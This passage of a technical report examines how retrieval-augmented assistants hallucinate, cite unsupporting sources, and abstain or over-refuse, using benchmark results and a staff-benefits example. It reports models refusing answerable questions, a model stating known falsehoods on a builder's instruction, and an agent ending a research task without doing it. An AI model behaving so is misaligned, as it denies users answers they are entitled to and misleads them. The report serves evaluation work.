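| "I don't know" at random | 26.8 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 |
| "I don't know" when insufficient | 25.0 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 |

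Models fine-tuned with added "I don't know" examples declined more often than those fine-tuned on right answers alone, but less often than models with no fine-tuning. Every fine-tuned version gave more wrong answers than the original model on both HotPotQA and Musique. According to the paper's introduction, fine-tuning may increase abstention, but it did so only relative to the version trained on right answers alone.

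The way Joren and colleagues selected models may have contributed to this result. Because training was unstable, they kept the saved version with the highest share of correct answers, a criterion that favours guessing. The result is a reason for caution about this training method on two small models, but it isn't strong evidence against training in general.

### Why a model answers without evidence

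A model may give a wrong or unsupported answer because it recognises a subject without knowing the fact in question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and traced how the features strengthen or suppress one another.

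Researchers found "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks the model a question. Familiar names activate other features that suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated these suppressing features, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

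The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues think the familiar name probably suppressed the default to decline. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this is one well-supported mechanism in one model.

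A behavioural test on later models is consistent with this. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to decline questions about the invented items and guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training data, which gives the model just enough information to attempt a guess.

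Neither study tested a company's policy pages. A page full of familiar terms such as "parental leave" could plausibly have a similar effect on a model that lacks the rule for contractors, but this is a guess.

Another cause is a conflict between what the model learned in training and what the passages say. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024) tested this by giving models passages that contradicted facts they had learned. Models often accepted a false passage if it was coherent and convincing, but when the context held evidence on both sides, they tended to favour the side that matched what they had learned. A lone outdated page could therefore easily mislead the benefits assistant. If the pages disagree, it may choose the rule common at other firms instead of going by the dates.

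Text in the prompt can override knowledge in recent models too. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, one of its 2026 models, is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow a builder's instructions to state something it knows is false, when it judges the harm to be low. So the trace should include the builder's instructions, which may still contain a rule from an earlier policy.

Distracting passages are a third cause. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) added irrelevant sentences to school maths problems, and models solved fewer of them. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, ten irrelevant passages instead made a small model decline questions it should have answered. Models may also miss a fact because it is in the middle of a long context.

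A builder can separate these causes by changing the context and asking again, several times for each version because answers vary:

- **Keep only the right passage.** If the answer becomes correct, the other passages were distracting the model, or the right one was hard to find among them.
- **Remove all the passages.** If the model gives the same wrong answer, it may come from training.
- **Change a fact in the right passage.** If the passage now allows eight weeks of leave and the model still answers "six", it isn't following the passage.

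### Whether the citation supports the claim

A citation can point to a real document that doesn't support the sentence it is attached to. In an example from HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, an answer states that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cites the paper that introduced the benchmark. The paper exists and the citation details are correct, but it requires SimpleQA's questions to have answers that don't change over time.

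The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second model writes two follow-up questions, so every conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. For all subjects except coding, the judge samples up to five claims from each response, searches the web and opens the full sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim. For coding, the judge flags a whole response if it contains an invented installation step, import or function call.

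Fan and colleagues tested two models from late 2025 with and without web search. The table gives their hallucination rates in percent.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
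| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search clearly helped on average, and in six of the eight pairs. The other two got slightly worse, with rates rising 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on coding. Given the numbers of claims and responses, both rises are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases without search varied more than this, from 25.7% to 46.4%, depending on how much it reasoned before answering. So the results don't show that search does harm in these two subjects, or that it always helps. The HalluHard site puts both models at around 30% with search, which is accurate only for Opus 4.5.

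Even a rate of 30% is high when it counts individual claims. A response with five claims would contain 1.5 unsupported ones on average.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues separated wrong references from real ones that didn't support the claim. With search, bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Unsupported content also fell, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but remained far more common than bad references. Search is good at finding a real paper, but the model often couldn't open the PDF to check the details. Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopedia pages, which may explain part of its lead.

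Mistakes can also persist through a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first response reappeared in later ones. If the benefits assistant cites the wrong page once, its next answer may rely on that mistake, so the trace should start from the first turn.

Easier tests give much lower hallucination rates. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* cover GPT-5 thinking, a 2025 model, on three sets of prompts for longer factual answers. With browsing, its rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0% on FActScore, and from 1.1% to 0.7% and 1.4% to 0.8% on the other two sets. HalluHard used different models, prompts and grading rules, so the rates aren't comparable, but search reduced errors in both cases.

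System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, can mislead a builder who looks only for a hallucination score. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, which are asked without documents or search, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Like AA-Omniscience, this test doesn't measure how well a model reads retrieved pages. The factual tests that *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, also ran without web search.

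The builder of a private assistant has to check citations against the firm's own pages. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a method from the search company Vectara that gives a judge model a varied set of human-labelled hallucinations. This made automatic grading substantially better. A benefits team could show its own judge a few real errors, such as an answer that omits the twelve-month condition.

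### When a good citation isn't the real source

Even when a cited page fully supports a claim, the citation doesn't prove that the model used the page. Suppose a user asks how much leave a firm gives its employees, and the model learned in training that many firms give sixteen weeks. It could answer "sixteen weeks" from memory, then cite the firm's page because it contains the same number. Checking the citation wouldn't reveal that the answer came from memory.

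The problem appears when the firm changes its policy to eighteen weeks and the model still answers "sixteen", perhaps with a citation to the updated page. The builder can find this fault early by changing the number in a test copy of the page and checking whether the answer changes to match. Deleting the cited passage is a weaker test, because another passage may contain the same fact, or the model may decline only because it has nothing left to cite.

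If the answer changes to match the edited passage, it depends on that passage, at least for that question. If it stays the same, it may be correct today, but the assistant can't be relied on to update its answers when the documents change.

### Diagnosing the employees-only answer

Suppose the assistant replies "No, contractors can't take parental leave" and cites the page that gives all employees sixteen weeks. The log lists no other relevant page in the context, so the passages were insufficient.

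The builder then searches the collection by hand. If the twelve-month rule turns up on a page about "contingent workers", the search failed to connect that term with "contractors", and better embedding search or query rewriting might fix it. Pasting that page into the context should produce the right answer, including the twelve-month condition. If the model still answers "No", it also has trouble using the page. If no page covers contractors, HR has to supply the rule.

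The model made a separate mistake by answering at all. To find out why it did, the builder can ask the same question several times without any pages in the context. If the model still answers "No", it may be repeating what it learned about other firms. If it declines without the page but answers "No" with it, the page probably prompted the answer, and the model treated silence about contractors as a ban. The opposite error would be to assume that contractors are employees and answer "Yes, sixteen weeks".

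The citation also fails, although the page exists and covers the right subject. A check that only confirmed the link worked would have passed it.

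## Instructions to abstain, and why answerable requests get declined

If an assistant answers "No, contractors can't take parental leave" from a page about employees, the obvious fix is to instruct it to decline when the pages don't settle the question. The instruction will prevent some number W of wrong answers, but it will also lose some number L of right ones. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c and declining scores 0, the instruction changes the total score by cW − L. It therefore improves the score when c > L/W, the number of right answers lost for each wrong answer prevented.

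### What a written rule gains

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 existing or adapted datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and answerable ones for comparison. They made maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. In a problem about a ladder sliding down a wall, for example, this removed the ladder's length.

The study tested 20 models, mostly from 2024, and measured recall, which is how often a model abstained on questions where it should have. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, at 71%. Size made little difference within the Llama 3.1 family, where the model with 8 billion parameters scored 66% and the one with 405 billion scored 68%. The judge model agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample, so gaps of a few points mean little.

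Kirichenko and colleagues then wrote a longer system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. They instructed the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing if the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification if the question was vague or rested on a false assumption. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models. The paper plots the gain but gives no number for it. Mohammadi's pilot is therefore a better guide to how large the effect can be. In that pilot, one added instruction removed nearly all the unsupported claims.

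Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall much, but this is limited reassurance because precision depends on the mix of questions. If a model declines 70% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones, and half of all questions are unanswerable, 93% of its abstentions are appropriate. If only one question in twenty is unanswerable, which may be closer to what a benefits assistant faces, precision drops to 42%, and most of the employees it turns away should have had an answer.

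The same study found that training models to reason at length made them abstain less. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B abstained on 46% of the questions that called for it, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it came from. The rate was 43% for s1.1 32B, compared with 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The paper's "24%" average drop is therefore 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original rate. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points, respectively.

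On the ladder problem, s1.1 identified the missing length, tried several plausible values, worked backwards from the answer options and picked one. The test may have made this more likely, because the researchers cut the reasoning off at about 4,000 tokens and then prompted s1.1 with the words "Final Answer:". They also tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In those models, reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered average recall by only one or two points, so it can't by itself explain gaps of 20 points or more.

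Later results are mixed. Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models without retrieval, with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of them, by 14 points on average, and raised it in none. In many of the lost abstentions, the model instead claimed that the item in question didn't exist, and the finding changes if such claims count as abstentions. With retrieval, the effect varied by model. A builder should test an abstention rule at the reasoning setting employees will use.

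### How strongly to word it

Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) compared instructions of different strength in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*. Each of their 2,900 multiple-choice questions included the option "I Don't Know/None of the Above", and in half of the questions the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The standard prompt listed the "I Don't Know" option without comment. A mild clause added that wrong answers would have bad consequences, and an extreme clause applied emotional pressure. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of models that read images, used an extreme clause claiming that the user will be "imprisoned and fined" for any mistakes.

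The table gives results, in percent, for 900 questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. The researchers chose this topic because training data contain little about it.

| Model | Unanswerable, declined: standard | Mild | Extreme | Answerable, right: standard | Mild | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.8 | 50.8 | 62.2 | 48.0 | 42.6 | 38.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 27.3 | 65.1 | 54.2 | 32.8 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
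| Mistral 7B | 3.5 | 35.5 | 45.1 | 25.7 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.6 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 24.6 | 26.6 |

Threats didn't reliably make models decline more unanswerable questions than a plain warning did. Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-3.5 Turbo declined fewer with the threat than with the warning. These models are long out of date, and current ones may respond quite differently to either wording.

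According to the published rates, the extreme clause reduced GPT-4 Turbo's right answers on answerable questions by 9.6 per hundred and its wrong answers by about 13.4, so it lost about 0.7 right answers for each wrong one it prevented. On unanswerable questions, it prevented another 29.4 wrong answers per hundred and lost no right ones, which lowers the ratio over the whole set to about 0.2. Even this crude clause was worth having for anyone who minded a wrong answer nearly as much as they valued a right one. These figures are blurred by a flaw in the design, because a model that picks "I Don't Know/None of the Above" may be confidently rejecting the other options rather than abstaining.

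### How poor passages make a model decline

Poor search results can make a model decline even when the rule for declining stays the same. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on questions it should have answered, which they had picked by asking it each one repeatedly without passages. In the test without passages, the model got about 78% of them right. With ten irrelevant passages, it declined 35.5%, answered half wrongly and got only 14.5% right.

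Zhou and colleagues then trained the model in several ways. One method, R-tuning, trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. Another adds irrelevant passages to the training questions and rewards an answer only if the model knows it from memory. A third always includes a useful passage and always trains the model to answer. The table shows how often each version declined questions it should have answered, in percent.

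| Version | No passages | Ten irrelevant | One useful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 35.5 | 0 |
| R-tuning | 10.5 | 67.8 | 6.6 |
| Trained with irrelevant passages | 3.9 | 27.0 | 17.1 |
| Trained with useful passages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last version didn't become a better judge of its own knowledge. It stopped declining altogether, including when it should have.

For a benefits assistant, which may not answer from memory, the declines in the middle column are correct, since every passage there is irrelevant. The right-hand column matters more. There, one passage held the answer, and the original model never declined, but two of the trained versions did. The problem was worse for questions the model couldn't answer from memory. The published rates imply that the version trained with irrelevant passages declined about 29% of those, even though a passage held the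 answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such models rely on memory and neglect the useful passage. A benefits assistant can answer almost no questions from memory, so it would be highly vulnerable to this problem.

Models also differ in how often they decline when the text is sufficient to answer the question. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured an average rate of 12% for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and higher rates for small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 4 did very well at abstaining when it should, but the Claude models were also the most likely to abstain when they should have answered.

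### Noticing a flaw and naming it

An assistant that declines should give the right reason, because the employee's next step depends on it. An employee may need to message HR if the rule is missing, but only has to reword the question if it was ambiguous. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested declining and giving the right reason as separate skills in more than 30 models.

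Four of the tested models introduced flaws into questions and passages that leading models had handled correctly. The flaw could be an ambiguity, a contradiction, missing information, a false premise, a mismatch in the level of detail, or a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. Each flaw came in three strengths. The weakest left the question answerable, so declining was a mistake, while the other two called for a refusal. The tested model had to answer or give one of six refusal codes.

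With a single passage, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the right code for 73.0% of the unanswerable questions. With several documents, it chose the right code for only 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek R1, did so for 47.4%. Much of the difficulty was in naming the flaw. Some passages gave the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries for a question about a city's average income. On average, the models answered these questions only 6% of the time, but they named the flaw correctly just 8% of the time and reported missing information instead 82% of the time.

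Models noticed missing information more reliably in a single passage than in several documents, answering anyway in an average of 11.5% of such cases compared with 57%. The two tests used different questions and partly different models, so length doesn't explain the whole gap. The result is still a concern for a benefits assistant, which usually gets several passages at once.

GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable questions. Across models, those that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (a correlation of −0.78). A correlation between models doesn't prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, though Muhamed and colleagues describe it that way, and Claude Sonnet 4 did comparatively well at both noticing when to refuse and naming the reason. Letting it reason for up to 4,096 tokens improved its refusal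 accuracy by less than one point.

The 60% figure is probably higher than employees would see. Every "answerable" question in the test contained a small planted flaw, and the prompt listed six ways to refuse. One such question mentioned "banks" in a passage that was plainly about finance, and some models refused it as ambiguous. The RefusalBench prompt, which restricts the model to the supplied text, also seems to contribute to the refusals. When Thakur and colleagues used it on their Minecraft questions, models declined many that they could have answered.

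### Adding an "Unknown" option

Even one extra word in a list of permitted answers can work like an instruction to abstain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models some facts and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. They used 500 items from FLD, a set of machine-generated logic puzzles that take up to 20 steps, and 500 from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. Every item had a definite answer. The researchers then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third choice. (All figures are percentages.)

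| Model and test | Right, two choices | Right, with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |

Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Ling and colleagues call the effect abstention inflation. It was stable. The models chose "Unknown" again in all three repeats for 66.1% of the affected items, and moving that option to a different place in the list made little difference.

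Adding "Unknown" as a fifth choice to four-option questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and logic lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Relabelling the true/false choices as A, B and C changed little, so the lettering wasn't the reason for the small drop.

Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". Models chose the new word almost as often as "Unknown", with rates within 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would pick "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". They conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention, whatever it is called.

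Their prompts don't quite support this. In the random-word version, they still asked the model whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined" and then listed True, False and Cerulean as the options, so the model only had to match the leftover word to the leftover meaning. They never mentioned in the multiple-choice prompt that a question might be undetermined. People also expect an exam question to have its answer among the options, while "cannot be determined" is a normal answer in logic. Any of these differences could explain why the results changed much more in one format than in the other.

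The models still chose "Unknown" more often when it was the correct answer. They chose it 85.1% of the time on other items whose conclusions were undetermined, compared with 34.5% on items with a definite answer.

### Could the models have answered?

Ling and colleagues argue that the models could answer many of the items they abstained on. When the researchers continued each conversation and made the model choose between true and false, it was right about 66% of the time.

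But a coin would be right 50% of the time. Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Then the share it gets right is

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32.

About a third of the answers were known, and the rest were guesses. The paper's appendix derives the same figure. It varies by model and test, from about 5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD to 67%.

The paper treats 32% as a strict minimum, but the share the models could have answered the first time may have been smaller, because the rerun gave them help. They got a second attempt, and the follow-up message told them to pay more attention and said that reasoning could settle the question.

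The table allows another estimate without that help. On average, the option turned 34.6% of responses into "Unknown" and lowered accuracy by 19.8 points, so roughly 57% of the answers it replaced would have been right. Wrong answers fell from about 20.7% to 6.0%, which means the option removed about 1.3 right answers for each wrong one it prevented (19.8/14.7). The models did better without the option at c = 1, but at c = 9 it raised the average score per hundred questions from about −107 to 6.

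Abstaining on these items was therefore sensible if errors were serious. An answer that is 66% likely to be right is worth giving only if c is below about 2. A builder would want answers to the third that the model knew, without the guesses, but the "Unknown" option can't separate the two.

The paper has weaker evidence for its claim that the models' reasoning reaches the right answer and the last layers of the network then override it. A separate model read the reasoning behind the abstentions and found that 40.6% of it pointed to the right answer and 37.4% to the opposite one, a split that chance could easily produce. In the small open model Olmo 3 7B, the extra option did raise the probability of "Unknown" mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. The rise was largest in the version trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this training strengthens the effect. In the Gemma 4 family,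 the extra abstention that came with instruction training largely disappeared in the two biggest models.

The exact percentages may not hold for the public models. Ling and colleagues used the three commercial models through a partner company that hosts them itself, and they report that its versions perform very differently from the public ones.

### Why hard questions attract more declines

In the same study, models chose "Unknown" more often as the puzzles needed more steps (a correlation of 0.32). Part of this is reasonable, because a model is more likely to be wrong on a longer puzzle. But length doesn't fully explain the "Unknown" answers, since their rate could exceed 20% even for puzzles of one to three steps.

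A model can also mistake its failure to find a proof for the absence of one. In one FLD puzzle, GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether a character called Kendra was "presidential". When it could answer only "true" or "false", it linked five facts and correctly answered "true". When "Unknown" was also available, it stopped after finding no single fact that stated the link it needed. A prompt that allows only "true" or "false" implies that the facts settle the matter, which is a reason to keep looking. When the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, the explanation in at least 94.6% of cases was that the question had no determinable answer. This was wrong every time, but it is the explanation one would expect from a model that had looked for a proof and not found it.

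Training could make the confusion worse. A model may use the same words when it rightly says that a question has no answer and when it gives up on a hard question, so trainers who see only the final response reward both. Ling and colleagues explain the effect of instruction training this way, which is plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

The benefits assistant faces the same risk when an answer is spread across pages. One page might grant leave to "contingent workers" after twelve months, and another might define that term to include contractors. No single page states that contractors can take leave, so the assistant may fail to connect the two and wrongly report that the policy doesn't cover them.

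### Whether agents give up early

Recent tests mostly show that agents keep working on hard tasks rather than abandoning them in the same way, even though they have many more steps to get through.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave agents planning problems, some of which had no solution. Agents wrongly claimed that no plan existed in only 1 of 1,440 attempts at solvable problems, but they recognised that none existed in just 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%) at unsolvable ones. *AgentAbstain* paired tasks that an agent should carry out with versions that it should decline. Across 17 models, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on the tasks that agents should carry out. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents that carried on with an infeasible task used two to five times as many tokens as when they stopped early.

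Agents sometimes stop too soon, but the clearest recent case looks more like a misunderstanding than giving up. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was given a research task it could have completed. It sketched a hypothesis, wrote that it was ready for the next instruction and ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds, without writing any code. A single run can't show how common this is.

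*SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling agent errors, attributes this kind of stop to the agent mistaking partial success for completion. It recommends completion criteria that cover the whole task. If a user asks how long leave lasts and how to apply for it, the builder could require the agent to answer each part or say what is missing before it finishes.

### Checking for over-abstention

A builder can find out what an abstention rule costs by rerunning requests that the assistant declined:

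1. Take a sample of declined requests from the log, each with the exact text the model received. Someone who knows the policies should mark the ones that the passages did answer, and write down the right answers.
2. Repeat those requests unchanged several times, since some declines are chance.
3. Remove the opt-out and repeat them. This means deleting the instruction to decline and any "unknown" option, and changing nothing else. Use a new conversation and don't hint that an answer exists, or the model gets the help that Ling and colleagues' follow-up message gave.
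4. Put the opt-out back, keep only the passages that contain the answer, and repeat them again.

The builder should also run the third step on requests that the assistant rightly declined. If the assistant now invents answers to many of them, the rule is preventing errors.

Suppose the builder finds 60 declined requests that the passages answered, and that c = 9, so an answer needs to be 90% likely to be right. Without the opt-out, the assistant gets 42 right (70%) and 18 wrong. If these were yes-or-no questions, the know-or-guess formula would give a known share of only 40%. Dropping the rule would recover 42 right answers but add 162 points in penalties.

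With the rule back in place and only the right passages in the context, the assistant answers 55 of the 60 and gets 54 right, which adds 45 points. A real search would gain less, because hand-picked passages are the best case. Even so, the comparison shows that the builder should leave the rule alone and work on keeping irrelevant passages out of the context.

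## Deciding whether to search again, ask, act or stop

After each search, an agent has to choose its next step. An agent using the staff-benefits pages could search again, answer, ask the employee a question, take an action such as filing a leave request, or stop and refer the employee to HR. The choice depends mostly on who or what could supply the missing information.

| Option | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
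|---|---|---|
| Search again | The missing fact is probably in the documents, and different words might find it | The search costs time and money, and may return a misleading page |
| Answer | The passages settle the question | The employee relies on a wrong answer |
| Ask the employee | Only the employee knows the missing fact, and it would change the reply | The employee does extra work for nothing |
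| Act | The facts are settled and the employee has approved this action | The agent may not be able to undo it |
| Stop | Neither the documents nor the employee can supply the fact | One more search might have found it |

### What another search gains

The gain from extra searches shrinks quickly. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested Search-R1, an agent trained with reinforcement learning to search, on 200 questions. The agent answered 18.5% correctly without searching, 34.0% with one search, 43.0% with two, 46.0% with three and 47.0% with four.

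When Search-R1 chose when to stop searching, it made 523 searches, about 2.6 per question, and answered 46.5% of questions correctly. It made 143 of those searches when it could already have given the right answer. On 60 questions the extra searching only wasted effort, but on 10 it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Stopping at the best point on every question would have raised accuracy to 51.5%, but no real agent could do this because it would need to know the right answers in advance.

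Extra searching could do more harm when a question has no answer, since many of the results could mislead the assistant. Xie and colleagues tested this with their 1,188 matched questions, half of which are unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others have a false premise, like the question about tigers' eggs, or lack a detail, like the question about the capital of Georgia. Nine models answered the whole set twice, once from memory and once with up to ten searches of Wikipedia.

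The paper reports that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0%, from 55.5% to 68.8%, and lowered abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%, from 54.7% to 47.7%. These are relative changes, equal to a rise of 13.3 percentage points and a fall of 7.0. The 54.7% seems to be an error, because the nine figures behind it average 53.6%.

Most of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The table gives percentages, with averages recalculated from the results for each model.

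| | Answerable, right: no search | With search | Unanswerable, abstained: no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 55.5 | 68.8 | 53.6 | 47.7 |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0 | 54.2 | 60.8 | 27.5 |
| The other eight | 58.0 | 70.7 | 52.7 | 50.2 |

Hermes3-3B accounts for 63% of the total fall in abstention. The other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi K2, abstained slightly more often with search. So the results don't support the general claim that search badly harms abstention.

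Search left the eight models' abstention on questions nobody can answer at about 63%, but lowered it by about 4 points on each of the other two kinds. The models were worst at questions with a missing detail, abstaining on only 27% of them even without search. An assistant should usually ask for the missing detail, so this weakness matters more to a builder than the effect of search.

### Measuring the cost

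Xie and colleagues measure efficiency in tokens per correct response, where a correct response is either a right answer or a proper abstention:

tokens per correct response = total of (generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches) ÷ number of correct responses

Suppose the benefits agent generates 400 tokens per question, takes in 4,000 and searches twice. Each question counts as 400 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,400 tokens. If 80% of its responses are correct, that is 3,000 tokens per correct response.

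Search doubled this figure on average across the nine models, from 382 to 765. Xie and colleagues treat a rise as a sign of over-searching, which is too strict. If a third search adds 875 tokens to each question and raises the share of correct responses from 80% to 82%, the number of tokens per correct response rises by a third, to about 3,990. But each extra correct response takes 43,750 tokens (875 ÷ 0.02), which cost 44 cents at $10 per million, and that is cheap if it saves someone from planning leave they can't take.

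The weight of 500 tokens per search is also doubtful. The paper derives it from a price of $5 per thousand searches and GPT-4o-mini's price of $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, a search costs as much as 8,333 output tokens. A weight of 500 would fit a model priced at $10 per million output tokens. A builder should use current prices and still count wrong answers separately, because this measure treats a wrong answer and a needless decline alike.

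The paper's better evidence of waste comes from limiting how often o4-mini could search. Averaged over both halves of the set, its accuracy was 57.4% with no searches, 60.9% with up to three and 60.1% with up to nineteen. The number of tokens used per correct response rose from 722 to 9,120, and abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%.

On questions they answered correctly, models searched 0.62 times on average when 0.36 would have been enough. This is about 70% more than necessary, but only about a quarter of a search extra per question. Searching a poor document collection was far more wasteful. When six models searched a noisy collection of web pages instead of Wikipedia, their cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high and their accuracy on answerable questions was 1.3 points lower.

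### Pages that say there is no answer

People mostly write down what they know. They rarely write that something is unknown or that a rule doesn't exist, so an agent that finds nothing can easily conclude that it hasn't searched hard enough.

Xie and colleagues had a model sort the passages that searches had returned for unanswerable questions. Some passages seemed to support an answer, while others indicated that there was none, for example by calling the matter uncertain. The six tested models abstained on 16–20% of questions when all the evidence seemed to support an answer, and on 89–99% when all of it indicated that there was none. But only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated that a question had no answer.

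This doesn't prove that the passages caused the abstentions. Many pages describe a famous unsolved problem as unsolved, but a model would probably recognise it without them. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind to the collection for each question raised abstention by only 3.6 points. The researchers suggest that the search ranked these documents too low, or that other passages outnumbered them.

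A firm controls its own pages, so HR could write a short one titled "Parental leave for contractors" that reads "We have no parental leave policy for contractors. Ask the HR helpdesk." The title matches the question, so the search should find it, and the agent can then cite the page when it says there is no policy. The page has to be true, and someone has to delete it when the firm adopts a policy.

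Telling the six models that abstaining was acceptable worked better than the artificial documents. It raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%, and cut the cost per correct response by about a quarter.

In conversations of up to nine turns, GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on a final unanswerable question if all the earlier questions had been answerable. Most employees ask several ordinary questions before a hard one, so a test that contains only opening questions will probably make an assistant look more careful than it is.

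### When the agent can change things

An agent with the right tools can take actions that may be hard to undo, such as cancelling a booking or sending money. *AgentAbstain* tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task, and refuse the other or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in only one respect, which may be the request, the data or the tools.

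An agent can face eight kinds of obstacle. It could notice five before using any tool: a missing detail, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, high stakes and a lack of suitable tools. The other three appear only once it starts work: tool failures, conflicting sources and new risks.

Each pair has one task the agent should carry out and one it should refuse, and the agent passes only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores 25% at most. The 17 models tested averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) tied, since each model ran each task once and the margin of error is about 5.5 points. Newer models have since replaced both.

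Opus 4.7 scored 64.1% when the researchers ran it in a different harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. This result is in the paper's appendix and contradicts the paper's description of 60% as a ceiling that no model crossed.

On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. Success on one kind of task barely predicted success on the other. If anything, a model that completed a task was slightly less likely to decline the paired version it should have declined. Conflicting evidence was the hardest obstacle, with an average score of 28%, and a lack of tools was the easiest, at 67%. For the benefits agent, this suggests contradictory policy pages are a greater danger than a missing leave-booking tool.

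A separate analysis distinguishes how well a model tells the two kinds of task apart from how readily it acts. The first is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

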